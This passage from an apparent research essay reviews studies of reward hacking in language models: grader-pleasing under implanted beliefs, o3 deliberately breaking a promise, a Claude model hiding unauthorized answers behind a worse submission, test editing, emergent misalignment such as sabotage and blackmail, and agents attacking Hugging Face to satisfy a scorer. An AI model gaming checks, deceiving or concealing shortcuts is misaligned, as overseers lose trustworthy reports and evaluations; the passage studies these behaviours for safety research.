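For the late snapshot, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in the first case as in the second, compared with about twice as high for the early one. The late model's beliefs about who wanted what clearly affected its choice, and the 9% figure shows that it could keep a promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

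Because the comparison reverses two beliefs at once, it shows that the models gave the grader's wishes more weight than the leadership's, but not that they ignored the leadership's. Højmark and colleagues had first tried changing one belief at a time, but models used the changed belief to infer what the other parties wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain programming style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style.

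Højmark and colleagues also implanted beliefs about matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and set users' wishes against an invented European law. If users' wishes had a strong pull of their own, they should easily have beaten the law. Across 14 programming tests, the gaps between parties other than the grader stayed small, while the grader's advantage over each of them grew during training. The small gaps suggest that users' wishes had no strong pull of their own. They could also mean that users and the law had equally strong pull, but this seems unlikely because the researchers included the law as a weak control.

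The method has weaknesses. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The evidence about training comes from a single run. For most of the test models, the method correctly identified which party they had been trained to please, but one trained to please users still favoured the grader in three of four tests.

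Evidence from inside a network doesn't depend on implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Pushing the network's activity away from that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Like the number that redirected the mouse in the maze, the representation helped determine behaviour.

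All four conditions seem to hold in some transcripts. One copy of the late o3 snapshot recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure. It noted that the grader would fail an honest answer, described its own plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues say that they selected this example, so it shows only that such reasoning occurs. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without authorization, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model's understanding that people would object affected only how it concealed the shortcut.

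### The same shortcut with permission

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to stop models from learning to write code that passes the visible tests and fails on everything else. The method changes the training prompts to ask for that kind of code, then trains the model to write it. In four settings, models trained this way picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of what the training was supposed to teach.

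In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid applied the idea to reward hacking, using programming tasks from the company's real training. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

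Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told the model about two ways to cheat. They scored it on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored worse than models that never learned to cheat, while models that cheated with permission scored about the same as the latter.

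Klassen's table could not show a difference like this, because a lap changes its entries in the same way whether the designer permits or forbids it. In the language models, the effect of rewarding a shortcut depended on how the prompt described it. A natural interpretation is that a model learns to act against its developers' wishes in general from cheating without permission, but not from cheating with permission.

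A less interesting explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees a prompt like the one used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports this in part. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious assistant, and it later behaved badly under several other prompts, including a harmless one. The model had evidently kept some of what it learned, and a suitable prompt could bring it out. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts worked better if they already drew out the behaviour strongly before training. That fits a simpler mechanism, in which training changes the model less because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour.

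The effect of permission is also not fully established. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on programming contests. The models cheated consistently, but only some of them misbehaved more widely, and a prompt that asked them to cheat produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions from this result.

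Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the models that had received no permission, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

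A model's statements about a shortcut can therefore differ from whatever governs its later behaviour. This makes o3's "no" weaker evidence that o3 regarded the shortcut as a violation when it chose it. It also casts some doubt on the results of Højmark and colleagues, who implanted beliefs with the same technique. The doubt is smaller there because Jose and Stastny found that documents did steer later behaviour when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a certain style of ethical reasoning, but failed to override an old one. Beliefs about which quotation marks a grader prefers are new to the model, though beliefs about whether developers want honesty may not be.

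### Finding a loophole and seeking the reward

Even a model that knowingly takes a shortcut may not be seeking reward. In METR's tests, the models received no reward because their scores weren't used in training. METR treats the cheating as a habit carried over from earlier training on similar tasks.

The argument that a trained agent needn't seek reward applied poorly to the optimal table, but it has a version for language models. It separates specification gaming, such as writing the expected test results into the code, from attempts to increase the reward signal for its own sake, such as overwriting the reward function to report the highest possible number. Nearly all the known cases are specification gaming. o3's redefinition of the equality test is close to the border because it interfered with the scoring, but o3 did this to make an answer pass.

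A model's chain of thought may mention reward for several reasons. The model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeat how AI systems talk in its training texts. It may seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself, or for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs about the grader, and the late snapshot's behaviour changed with them, which helps to exclude the loose use of the word. This result doesn't separate the other explanations. A model playing the part of an AI that seeks reward would also follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks reward as a means or an end.

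Pretraining has weakened one reason to doubt that models could come to seek reward. An agent trained from scratch can't aim at reward until it has a concept of reward, and by then training may have fixed its habits. A language model has read about reward before its first rewarded task, so training can strengthen whatever thoughts about reward it already has.

Training with rewards seems to encourage shortcuts. In four pairs of open models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the version with more reward-based training gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. They couldn't tell how much of the increase came from rewarded cheating and how much from a general change in how the models reason. Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they cheated by editing tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards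 the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The implanted documents had never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught the models more than how to edit tests.

OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. They seemed to be trying to get a scorer to accept their results, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

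### Being told a goal and having it

A sceptic can accept all four conditions and still deny that the model abandoned the user's goal, because stating a goal in a prompt doesn't make it the model's own. Similarly, a clerk who is told when she starts work that the firm exists to serve its customers doesn't adopt that aim just by hearing it. If she then spends the day making her figures look good, she has ignored an instruction but hasn't given up a goal of her own.

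The objection is right about the word "abandoned". But the clerk still ignored an instruction she understood, and we can criticise her for that without claiming that she ever shared the firm's aim. On the normative reading, the bicycle agent's loop violates a standard that exists only in the designer's head. When a language model reads an instruction, recognises that a shortcut violates it and takes the shortcut anyway, the model also represents the standard it violates, which a Q-table can't do.

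The sceptic could reply that a thermostat also ignores spoken requests. The second and fourth conditions distinguish disregarding an instruction from ignoring it in this way. A model that cheats at the same rate whatever the prompt says therefore gives the least evidence that it disregarded anything, even though it looks like the worst offender, because we would expect the same behaviour if the instruction had no influence. The evidence is stronger when a model usually obeys a rule but breaks it when the grader's approval depends on doing so.

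In some runs, a model may have had the intended goal for a while. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training, first published by Bowen Baker and colleagues in 2025. In one passage, the model begins with "Still timeouts" and then proposes the "simplest hack", which suggests that it had been trying to write working code and gave up when the code ran too slowly. This is much closer to the historical reading than anything in Klassen's row. But the model may have wanted only to pass the tests from the start, and first tried to do so by writing working code.

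The promise-breaking transcript doesn't have this ambiguity, because the model had decided to use the tool before it promised not to, and so never aimed to keep its word. The graphics routine is harder to judge, because it includes a real computation that would run when the scorer was absent, which o3 didn't need if it wanted only a high score. This may mean that the user's goal still influenced the code somewhat, or just that programs of this kind usually include such a computation. An experimenter could investigate by telling the model that nobody will score the routine and checking whether it spends its effort on making the real computation fast.
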